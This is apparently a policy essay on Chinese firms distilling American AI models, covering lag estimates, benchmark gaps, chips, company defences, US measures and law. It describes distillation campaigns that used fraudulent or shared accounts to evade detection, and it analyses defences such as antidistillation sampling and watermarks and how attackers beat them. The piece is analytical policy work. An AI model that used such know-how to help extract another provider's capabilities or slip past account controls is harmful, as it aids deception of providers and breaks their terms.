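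Better data may matter more than better training recipes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of each year's public recipe and public dataset from 2019 to 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Anyone can download those datasets, but the data that OpenAI and Anthropic have bought or produced is private and harder to reconstruct than an algorithm.

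The best counterexample comes from Magic, an American company that develops coding models. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports that the company matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the operations, for around $0.5 million. This saving is far more than tenfold and came from a company much smaller than OpenAI. However, Magic measured how well the models predict text, including private code, and a model can do well on that without being broadly useful. Magic also compared itself with the best open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic may have found similar savings and kept them secret, in which case Magic has only caught up with them in efficiency.

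### Copying methods

DeepSeek matched o1 in four months, and academic researchers came close to AlphaFold 2 in seven months with RoseTTAFold. Copying is quick, but Epoch AI doubts that it can make up for a tenfold compute gap.

A follower that learned a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it. If the training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. Finding out which details matter takes further time and experiments.

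Economists have tried to measure how much companies gain from research done elsewhere in their industry. Epoch AI cites one estimate that a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when others working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor stand-in for training efficiency, but an effect this size doesn't suggest that copying can replace nine-tenths of a compute budget.

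Copying also goes both ways. DeepSeek publishes more than OpenAI does, and researchers move in both directions between the richest companies and universities or smaller companies. A follower's advantage from copying is the difference between what it learns from the leader and what the leader learns from it, and this difference could be quite small.

### Training on rivals' answers

Epoch AI finds distillation the most convincing of the three, because a leading developer has no stronger model to learn from. It estimates a several-fold saving, based on R1's student models, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's mini models. The estimate is loose because the savings are in pretraining compute for R1's students, training tokens for Olmo 3 and the number of weights for the mini models, and nobody has a reliable way to convert these into one another.

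The amount of text is unlikely to limit the method. MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, a figure Epoch AI takes from Lambert, this comes to 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train R1's students. Even at an average of 1,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax would have collected more than twice as many as DeepSeek used.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities by less than a factor of ten. A model much smaller than the one it is distilled from loses knowledge, and its developer still has to build training environments and do its own reinforcement learning. A leading developer can also keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers. For a narrow skill such as competition mathematics, the reduction can be much larger than tenfold.

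### From a compute gap to months of lag

A threefold saving turns a tenfold gap into one of 10 / 3 = 3.3. The follower then trains as if it had about 30% of the leader's compute. How far behind this puts it depends on how quickly both companies are improving. If effective compute (the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows by a factor of g each year, a remaining gap of R corresponds to a lag of

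L = 12 × ln R / ln g months.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast methods improve. In Epoch AI's, the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year. The other two are about threefold and fourfold. The amount of computing has grown as well. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite research showing that the largest training runs had doubled in size every six months since 2010, or fourfold a year. Threefold better methods and fourfold more computing give g = 12, and the lag is

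12 × ln 3.3 / ln 12 ≈ 6 months.

If the follower can't get more chips and gains only from better methods, g = 3 and the lag is 13 months.

| Saving from borrowed knowledge | Remaining gap | Lag if only methods improve (g = 3) | Lag if chip supply grows too (g = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 25 months | 11 months |
| Twofold | 5 | 18 months | 8 months |
| Threefold | 3.3 | 13 months | 6 months |
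| Fivefold | 2 | 8 months | 3 months |
| Tenfold | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Growth in chip supply therefore matters about as much as distillation. A threefold compute saving from distillation cuts the lag roughly in half, and so does having a growing number of chips instead of a fixed one. An export control that lets a developer keep its existing chips but not add more can double its lag without making its models any worse.

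A higher estimate of the growth rate would shorten all of these lags. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at models that reached a given level of ability with less compute than any earlier model, and finds that the compute needed falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a tenfold gap amounts to a lag of 7 to 10 months, even without a separate saving from distillation. Subtracting a further threefold saving for distillation would count part of the benefit twice, because some of these models probably learned from stronger ones.

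For Zhipu alone, the gap may be closer to twentyfold. With a threefold saving and g = 12, the formula gives a lag of nine months, close to the eight months between GPT-5 and GLM-5.1. This agreement only weakly supports the threefold figure, because the saving implied by an eight-month lag depends on g. With a twentyfold gap, the implied saving is about 3.8-fold if g is 12 and almost tenfold if g is 3, and the lag alone can't show which is right. Total spending is also a rough guide to the compute used for one model, since it includes experiments and serving customers.

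### Why efficiency helps the leader too

The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance can fall very fast. According to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They describe the relationship between money and performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the amount spent on compute, f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. Either improvement lets a smaller company reach a level it couldn't afford before, which they call the access effect. It also lets every company get more performance for the same money, including the richest, and this is the performance effect.

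Suppose a capability, such as writing working cyber exploits, requires 100 units of effective compute. The leader has 100 and the follower has 10. If better methods triple each company's effective compute every year and neither buys more chips, the follower gains the capability after 25 months. By then, the leader has about 1,000 units, still ten times as many as the follower, and may have capabilities that nobody had at the start.

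Copying usually helps a company match what others have already built, but seldom helps it lead. At best, it gives the follower the same methods as the leader, and then the company with more compute builds the better model. To get ahead, the follower needs a method that the leader lacks and can't quickly copy. Training on a leader's answers has a similar limit, since the follower can't collect answers from a model that doesn't exist yet. Epoch AI points out that catching up does put the follower in a better position to exploit a good idea of its own.

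Pilz and colleagues started by assuming, for simplicity, that companies spend a constant amount, everyone has equal access to better methods, and nobody can use a model trained by someone else. They then relaxed all three assumptions. The leaders have widened the gap by increasing their spending faster than everyone else and keeping many of their methods secret. Open weights and APIs narrow it by letting followers benefit from training runs they didn't pay for.

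Performance ceilings also narrow the gap. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra compute now gains almost nothing there, and latecomers can catch up. Competition mathematics may be approaching such a ceiling, which would help explain why DeepSeek's V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but was far behind on new kinds of puzzle. But in direct contests such as financial trading, even a small lead can bring large rewards.

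Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to discover dangerous abilities first, and want them to use the lag before others catch up to warn governments and build defences. This works better in cybersecurity, where a defender can find and repair flaws, than in biology, where a stronger model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design.

### The measured gap

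SCSP read approximate scores for the best American and Chinese models from Epoch AI's chart of the index. The table combines these estimates with Epoch AI's scores for April 2026.

| Date | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | – | – | about 26 |
| January 2025 | about 142 | about 139 (DeepSeek-R1) | about 3 |
| November 2025 | about 154 | about 145 | about 9 |
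| April 2026 | 159 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 152 (Kimi K2.6) | 8 |
| July 2026 | 163 (Claude Fable 5) | 158 (Kimi K3) | 5 |

The gap in scores is much smaller than in 2023, but it hasn't narrowed steadily. Its size depends a lot on who has just released a model, and it was much larger a few weeks before Kimi K3 came out. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1, so a five-point difference between two models is not very precise.

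Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the frontier by 7 months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It also finds that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by 4 months and 8 points in early 2026. Four months is short for an 8-point gap, since OpenAI took more than 8 months to gain 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both figures can hold because the leading score rises in jumps, so a follower can be only a few months behind a jump and still many points below it.

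SCSP warns that a narrowing gap doesn't show what caused it to narrow. In SCSP's own data, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when reasoning models were new and DeepSeek had just reproduced the method largely through its own training. The gap then tripled during a year in which, according to the US agencies, Chinese companies were distilling American models on a large scale. But it might have grown even more without distillation, and nobody knows what Kimi K3 would have scored if Moonshot had never used Claude.

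Differences in training compute don't explain the scores well either. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, yet Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher (148.2 against 147.4). Kimi K2.5 came out six months later and may have gained from distillation, but Grok 4 was also inefficient by American standards, since GPT-5 scored higher than both with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

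The gap looks smaller on other measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the distance between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the remaining difference at 2.7% and compares it with private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Investment is a poor measure of compute, because much of the money goes to companies that don't train large models, so these figures don't show how efficiently Chinese developers use compute.

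A single score also hides a lot of variation between benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 finds that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, and Kimi K3 did much worse on the cyber tests run by the American and British governments.

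### Compute for experiments and users

Distillation mainly saves compute in training, but a developer also needs it to test ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), the author uses a simple model of how fast an AI company improves its methods:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With equally good staff and a tenth of the compute, a company would progress at 10^−0.45 = 0.35 times the leader's speed. The exponents are assumptions, but at about a third of Anthropic's pace, Zhipu would fall steadily further behind if it relied only on its own discoveries. Copying lets it skip many of the experiments that failed elsewhere and use its chips for the methods most likely to work.

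Serving users can take more compute than training. Processing a token takes about 2 × N operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses on each token, compared with 6 × N to train on one. Serving therefore overtakes pretraining once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which for DeepSeek-V3 is about 44 trillion. DeepSeek reported that V3 and R1 together processed about 434 billion input and output tokens on one day in February 2025, not counting repeated text that the company had stored. At that rate, serving would use as much compute as pretraining in a little over three months.

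Generating these tokens still takes compute when the method is borrowed, and the method can increase their number. Reasoning models generate far more tokens than ordinary chatbots. Taboga reports that Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens in one set of tests, about twice the median for other models. It produced 33 tokens a second, less than half as many as Fable 5. This speed doesn't prove a chip shortage, because a very large model would be slow on any hardware, but Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions suggests the company had little spare capacity.

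Serving a model also affects later ones, because companies learn from what users ask and where the model fails, and subscriptions help pay for the next training run. A developer that can't serve everyone who wants its model loses some of that feedback and revenue. Releasing the weights lets other companies serve the model, but those companies then see the conversations and collect much of the money.

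### Training and running models on Huawei chips

Huawei's Ascend chips could reduce this shortage, but they have been much more useful for running models than for training them. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips and couldn't complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers at its offices. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model.

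In 2025 Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights that uses 39 billion of them on each token, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. The chips processed 1.46 million tokens a second, or around 240 each. DeepSeek-V3, which is nearly the same size, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about 1,500 tokens a second per chip. By this measure, Huawei needed about six chips to match one H800. Part of the difference came from DeepSeek's use of faster, less precise arithmetic, and Huawei has since introduced better chips.

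Zhipu has gone further than most of its competitors in training models on Huawei hardware. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, an image generator trained entirely on that hardware. The model has only around 16 billion weights, so it is stronger evidence that the software works than that Zhipu could train a frontier model this way.

The results are closer for running models than for training them. In June 2025 Huawei engineers reported that a system of linked Ascend 910C chips produced 1,943 tokens a second per chip when running R1, while DeepSeek had reported an average of about 1,850 for its H800s. Huawei's figure comes from a controlled test and DeepSeek's from everyday service, so the two chips may not be equal. But running a model is easier to divide among weaker chips than training is, and a fault interrupts a few conversations instead of a training run across thousands of processors.

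A developer can therefore use Huawei's Ascend chips to serve its customers and keep its Nvidia chips for training and experiments. This helps even if nobody trains a leading model on Huawei hardware. The benefit depends on how many chips Huawei can supply, which is limited.

### Whether AI-run research will widen the gap

The richest companies can also use their compute to run large numbers of AI systems as researchers. Pilz and colleagues raised this possibility in a footnote in 2023, and Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that it could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

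There is now good evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, though people disagree about how much. Before selling shares to the public in November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold requires capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, had investigated the company with access to internal information. After reading METR's report, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

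METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half, because Anthropic also had good reason to buy more research compute as its researchers became more productive. Under either explanation, Zhipu or MiniMax would struggle to copy the speed-up without enough chips, because they would need them either to expand their research compute or to run AI researchers.

OpenAI has provided another kind of evidence. In November 2026 it published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen. For n tokens, the loss is

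−(1/n) × Σ log q(correct token),

where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) covers 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same hidden sample of OpenAI's code. Their loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

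This may have little to do with AI researchers. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of unused compute. The earlier data fit this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of hidden text is small.

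A similar doubt applies to Anthropic. In a late-2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have made large-scale reinforcement learning work a year later than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and also attributes it to reasoning models. A follower can copy a one-time gain like this more easily than a research process that keeps getting faster.

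Whatever its cause, faster progress in pretraining hurts developers who rely on distillation, because other models' answers help much more with post-training than with pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss doesn't include the gains from reinforcement learning, which can be very large. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was therefore of a kind that other developers could partly learn from its models' answers. This may be one reason Chinese developers stayed so close.

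Open-weight models give a rough estimate of how much progress comes from pretraining and how much from later training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares reasoning models whose pretrained versions predict text equally well. Their ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that holds more widely, about half of the improvement comes from later training. A follower could borrow much of that half, but would need its own chips, data and pretraining methods for most of the rest.

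Even a modest difference in research speed would compound. If AI-run research let a leader improve its methods sixfold a year while a follower managed threefold, a remaining gap of 3.3 would grow to 6.7 after one year and 13 after two. To keep the gap from growing, the follower would have to copy new methods about as fast as the leader found them. Announcements help followers do this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the loss figures gives competitors a clearer view of the company's position. Competitors now know that pretraining can still improve a great deal, much as they learned from o1 that reasoning could.

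So far, the gap in public scores hasn't widened. On the ECI, it was smaller in July 2026 than in April, even though OpenAI's pretraining had been improving quickly since February. But those scores cover only models that outsiders can test. The model with the lowest loss in OpenAI's data is internal and unreleased, so competitors can't train on its answers.

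## How American companies and the US government have responded to distillation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to sell their models' answers to millions of people while keeping a few competitors from training on them. They can't fully do both, because a student model learns from the same text that a customer pays for. The companies have made their answers less useful for training and tried to block suspected distillers, which usually makes the service somewhat worse for honest users. The US government has supplied information and threatened penalties, but neither of two bills aimed at distillation had become law by early December 2026.

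### What the companies have changed

OpenAI has shown customers summaries instead of raw reasoning traces since o1, and Anthropic has done so since Claude 4, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* Summaries leave out most of the small steps that a student model would learn from, but honest customers sometimes need those steps too. A programmer whose agent has deleted the wrong file can't see exactly where its reasoning failed, and a researcher studying the reasoning gets only a summary written by another model.

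Many providers have also stopped returning the probabilities of individual tokens, which researchers use to measure how sure a model is of its answer. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic went further in October 2026 by introducing "preserved thinking", which stops users from changing earlier parts of a conversation. This may also inconvenience developers, who often edit conversations for ordinary reasons, such as removing a mistake or shortening the conversation to save money.

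Some defences alter what the model reads or writes. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code showed that Anthropic's servers sometimes add descriptions of invented tools to the model's instructions. The purpose is presumably to spoil the transcripts as training data for other models, which could learn to call tools that don't exist. Anthropic did this silently, so paying customers could not know that their sessions contained false information.

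Companies also look for distillation in their traffic. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that compare requests with the patterns of known campaigns. The company has to look for patterns shared by many accounts, because a single account may look normal. The roughly 25,000 accounts in Alibaba's spring campaign averaged about 26 requests a day each, well below what a busy programmer might send.

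The main drawback of classifiers is false alarms. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and its classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and 99,750 honest ones, so about four in five flagged accounts would be honest. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would still flag about 10,000 honest accounts. Toner told the Senate Judiciary Committee that many possible measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate activity and interfere with normal business. Researchers who run thousands of similar test questions through a model are especially likely to look like distillers.

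Identity checks avoid some of this guesswork. Uren lists phone verification, payment cards and live biometric checks among the barriers to Chinese users. But these checks also exclude students outside China who have no credit card, and they force other people to give a software company a scan of their face. Uren describes a profitable trade in accounts that pass the checks, so the checks may inconvenience honest people more than the companies they are meant to stop.

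A distiller that loses its accounts at Anthropic can try OpenAI, so the companies benefit from sharing what they know about fraudulent accounts. They share some of this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. But their lawyers worry about antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell each other. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) argues that a narrow exchange of security information would probably be legal, but that companies won't share it quickly without official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission gave such guidance for cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress added legal protection in 2015. Toner also wants the Justice Department to clarify the rules. Honest customers would need a way to appeal, because a false alarm at one company could cut off their access to several.

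The most effective measure is to withhold the best model from general sale. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skills, and the restriction also made distillation harder, since a company can vet and monitor a short list of customers much more closely than millions of accounts. However, everyone else loses access to the best available model, including small security firms that could use it to find flaws in their own software, and the company loses revenue it needs for the next training run. Anthropic later put a strong model, Fable 5, on general sale, and in September it reported one case of unauthorized distillation involving its Fable or Mythos models.

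### How to judge a defence

A company that announces a new defence usually reports how much worse a student model becomes when it trains on the protected answers. Libon and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, argue that this number means little unless the company also says what kind of attacker it had in mind. They describe an attacker by three quantities:

(Q, D, P)

Q is the query budget, the total number of requests the attacker can make. D is the data budget, the number of different questions the attacker has. P is the interface profile, which covers what a customer can send to the model, what the company does to the answer, and what it returns.

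Researchers had usually tested defences with Q equal to D, so the hypothetical attacker asked each question once and trained on the answers. In practice, a company can reduce Q by closing accounts and limiting requests, and can change P by providing summaries and hiding probabilities. It has little influence over D, which depends on how many good questions the attacker can write or buy. An attacker with more requests than good questions can ask each question several times, while one with more questions than requests has to choose among them.

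Libon and colleagues tested this on antidistillation sampling, a defence that changes the words a model chooses. Under the defence, the probability of token i is proportional to

exp(zᵢ / T + λ × dᵢ)

where zᵢ is the token's usual score, T is the temperature, dᵢ estimates how much learning from that token would harm a student, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose that two words have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and that the defence adds 0.5 to the second word's score because it would mislead a student more. The probabilities become about 48% and 52%, so the model now slightly prefers the word it had considered worse.

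Honest customers also receive that worse word. In the original tests, the defence reduced student models' accuracy on school mathematics problems by about 40%, but it also reduced the teacher model's by about 20%. Few customers would pay for a model that much worse at simple arithmetic. A milder setting would degrade customers' answers less but would also give the company less protection.

Libon and colleagues repeated the tests with the same models and the same 5,231 questions but assumed a slightly more capable attacker. The students did significantly better than the original results had suggested, even when the attacker made no additional requests. This shows that whether a defence is judged effective can depend on an unstated assumption. Lawmakers or investors who rely on such a judgment may think that a company's models are better protected than they are. The experiment used small models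 and easy problems, so it doesn't show how the defence would perform on Claude.

Watermarks serve a different purpose. A watermark is a slight statistical preference for certain words, which a reader doesn't notice but the company can test for later. In one common method, a secret rule marks half of all tokens as "green" at each position, and the model favours them a little. Ordinary text of n tokens should contain about n/2 green ones, so the company calculates

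z = (number of green tokens − n/2) / √(n/4).

If 560 of 1,000 tokens are green, z is 3.8, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 unwatermarked texts. A student model trained on enough watermarked text may also favor green tokens. Watermarking wouldn't prevent distillation, but it could show that a particular model had learned from Claude, the point on which Anthropic's evidence is weakest.

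### From the April memorandum to the September advisory

The White House set out its policy on 23 April 2026 in NSTM-4, a memorandum from Michael Kratsios, the director of its science office, to the heads of government departments and agencies. Kratsios promised to tell American companies what the government knew about distillation campaigns, help them coordinate with each other, and work with them to develop good defensive practice. On penalties, he promised only to "explore a range of measures", so AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) made the policy sound tougher than it was.

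The next day, the State Department told American embassies to raise the matter with their host governments and sent a formal complaint to Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the American accusations "pure slander", according to Uren's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026).

In June a further presidential memo directed senior officials, including the defence secretary and the head of the NSA, to work with companies on preventing the theft or copying of advanced models. Government Executive (2026) reports that the memo also covered the security of data centres. Such security is more useful against someone who steals a model's weights than against a customer who collects its answers.

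The government's most forceful step came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both worldwide. On 30 June, it announced that the government had lifted the controls. Uren thinks the controls probably would have stopped Chinese companies from distilling these models, but only because they stopped nearly everyone from using them. Anthropic's paying customers lost access for those eighteen days, while its Chinese competitors could get around the restriction by using Anthropic's older models or those of other companies.

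Kimi K3's release in July brought distillation back to public attention. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, reported the accusation against Moonshot on 22 July. The next day, ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) opened talks on AI and digital policy in the Chinese city of Chengdu. According to APEC's *Ministers Seek Common Ground on AI's Future in the Asia-Pacific* (2026), they sought closer cooperation on AI because it was changing all their economies. APEC's commitments aren't binding, so even if the ministers discussed distillation, they could not have forced anyone to stop.

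The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory of 8 September partly fulfilled Kratsios's April promise by telling companies in some detail what the agencies believed was happening. The agencies said, for example, that Chinese companies had saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Providers can look for that pattern in their own records. The advisory imposed no penalties, and it appeared shortly before planned talks between President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

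### Bills and sanctions proposals

The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 22 April. It would give the administration 180 days to determine which foreign companies had extracted capabilities from American models and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The administration would then report to Congress, update its findings every year for three years, and publish a list of the companies responsible.

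Under the bill, officials would also have to decide by majority vote whether to put each company on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that BIS administers. The president could freeze the companies' American assets and ban dealings with them, but wouldn't have to. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends this discretion, arguing that a threat works better when the president can withdraw it in return for a change in behaviour. But a president who never intends to use the power can't threaten anyone with it.

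The assessment might be the most useful part of the bill because it could help settle how much distillation contributed to particular Chinese models. To do that, it would have to explain its evidence better than the agencies did in September.

In October, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed the more modest AI Cyber Defense Act. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of data and models. It would also help if NIST followed Libon and colleagues in stating which attackers a recommended defence can withstand.

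Harrigan argues that China has chosen to stay six to twelve months behind and copy American models for 5% to 10% of the cost, so that it can overtake the United States when American investment falters. Copying does cost less, but it's doubtful that Chinese companies are staying behind by choice. Companies as short of chips as Moonshot would probably buy more computing power if they could.

Neither bill had passed by early December. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to approve the Model Theft Act. The act's supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By October, the full House and a Senate committee had approved separate versions of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The House was still preparing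 the final text on 8 December, according to the date on the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House of Representatives, 2026).

The administration can act under existing law. Officials can put a company on the Entity List if they have only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it threatens American security or foreign policy interests. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) proposes first adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the list. If they continued their distillation campaigns, the president would forbid American cloud companies to rent them computing power for training, and sanction the individuals and proxy services involved. Full blocking sanctions on the companies would come last. At each stage, the government would tell the companies what they had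 to do to get the measures lifted.

Zhipu's case suggests that the first of these steps would do little to stop distillation. BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 over its work for the Chinese military, and Anthropic still caught it making millions of requests to Claude in the summer of 2026. A listing makes it harder to buy American chips and other controlled goods. But Anthropic already refuses to sell to these companies, so a further ban would do little to stop one that uses a false name.

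Blocking sanctions would hurt more, because banks and cloud companies in other countries might also refuse to deal with a sanctioned developer. They would also hurt American companies that have built products on Chinese models. If Anysphere has a commercial agreement with Moonshot, for instance, it might have to stop paying Moonshot or seek a licence. It is less clear whether sanctions could stop anyone from downloading free weights, because the main American sanctions law exempts "informational materials" and a court might have to decide whether weights qualify.

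The administration has so far held back. In mid-June Reuters reported that officials had been ready to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List but decided against it to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. By mid-October they had listed no Chinese open-weight developer over distillation, according to Zhou. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China again recommended penalizing unauthorized extraction and working with allies. Their joint report also found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models, a trade that penalties for false accounts would not cover.

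### What existing law forbids

No American law forbids training one model on another model's answers. A developer can do it with its own models, with open-weight models whose licences allow it, or with a closed model whose owner agrees. The legal case against the Chinese companies therefore depends on how they got the answers and what they promised in return.

The most straightforward claim is breach of contract, which is how Toner describes the campaigns. An American company can close the account and sue for damages. But it would have to prove that the Chinese developer had accepted its terms, either directly or through someone acting for it, and it might find only a reseller with no connection to the developer. A developer that buys old transcripts from a data vendor hasn't agreed to Anthropic's terms. A company that won could also struggle to collect, because Chinese courts seldom enforce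 American judgments. Alibaba is more exposed than most, as Anthropic pointed out to senators in June, because it operates in the United States and its shares trade in New York.

US copyright law helps the companies less. It protects only works with a human author, so text that a model has written by itself probably has no copyright owner. The companies' terms have also generally given customers whatever rights exist in the answers. Finally, copyright protects wording but not the learned methods that mainly make a student model valuable.

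Another reason for American developers not to rely on copyright is that they defend their own training on books and articles as fair use, which allows some copying without permission. This makes it hard for them to argue that training on a chatbot's answers must be unlawful. In June 2025 a federal judge in California accepted the fair use argument for Anthropic's training on books, but not for the pirated copies it had kept in a permanent library.

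Trade-secret law fits better, at least for hidden reasoning traces. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A trace that the company deliberately hides could qualify, though an answer sold to any customer is hardly secret. American law allows people to learn a secret by taking apart a product they obtained honestly, but not by "improper means" such as misrepresentation, which plausibly includes using a false account.

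A court could also consider the answers together. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that using a program to collect millions of life insurance quotes from a competitor's website could amount to stealing the underlying database, even though each quote was public. Toner similarly suggests that distillation might count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. The outcome is uncertain because a model's abilities are much harder to define than a database. The same uncertainty weakens a 2022 sanctions law on intellectual property, which applies only to trade secrets.

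Computer fraud law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that someone entitled to see information doesn't break this law merely by using that information for a forbidden purpose. A customer with a genuine account who trains a competing model on Claude's answers has therefore probably committed no computer crime. A company that returns under a false identity after Anthropic has banned it would have a weaker defense. *The Case for Imposing Costs* describes a computer fraud charge as potentially more suitable than theft of trade secrets, but says prosecutors would struggle to bring anyone in China to court.

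An indictment could still make travel risky for an engineer. Uren reports that in spring 2026 Italy extradited a Chinese man to the United States on hacking charges, after police arrested him while he was on holiday in Milan.

Export law barely covers ordinary chatbot answers, and BIS has generally not treated using software on an American server as exporting it. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the government can still use export controls to shut off a particular model. But controlling every use of a model also restricts honest customers, which controlling only the use of its answers for training would not do.

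Several laws may therefore apply to the use of false accounts, but none clearly covers the training itself. In testimony in May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies recommended closing this gap by making it a crime to intentionally distil a model in violation of its terms of service. A private company could then change what counts as a crime by changing its terms.

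### Whether to do more

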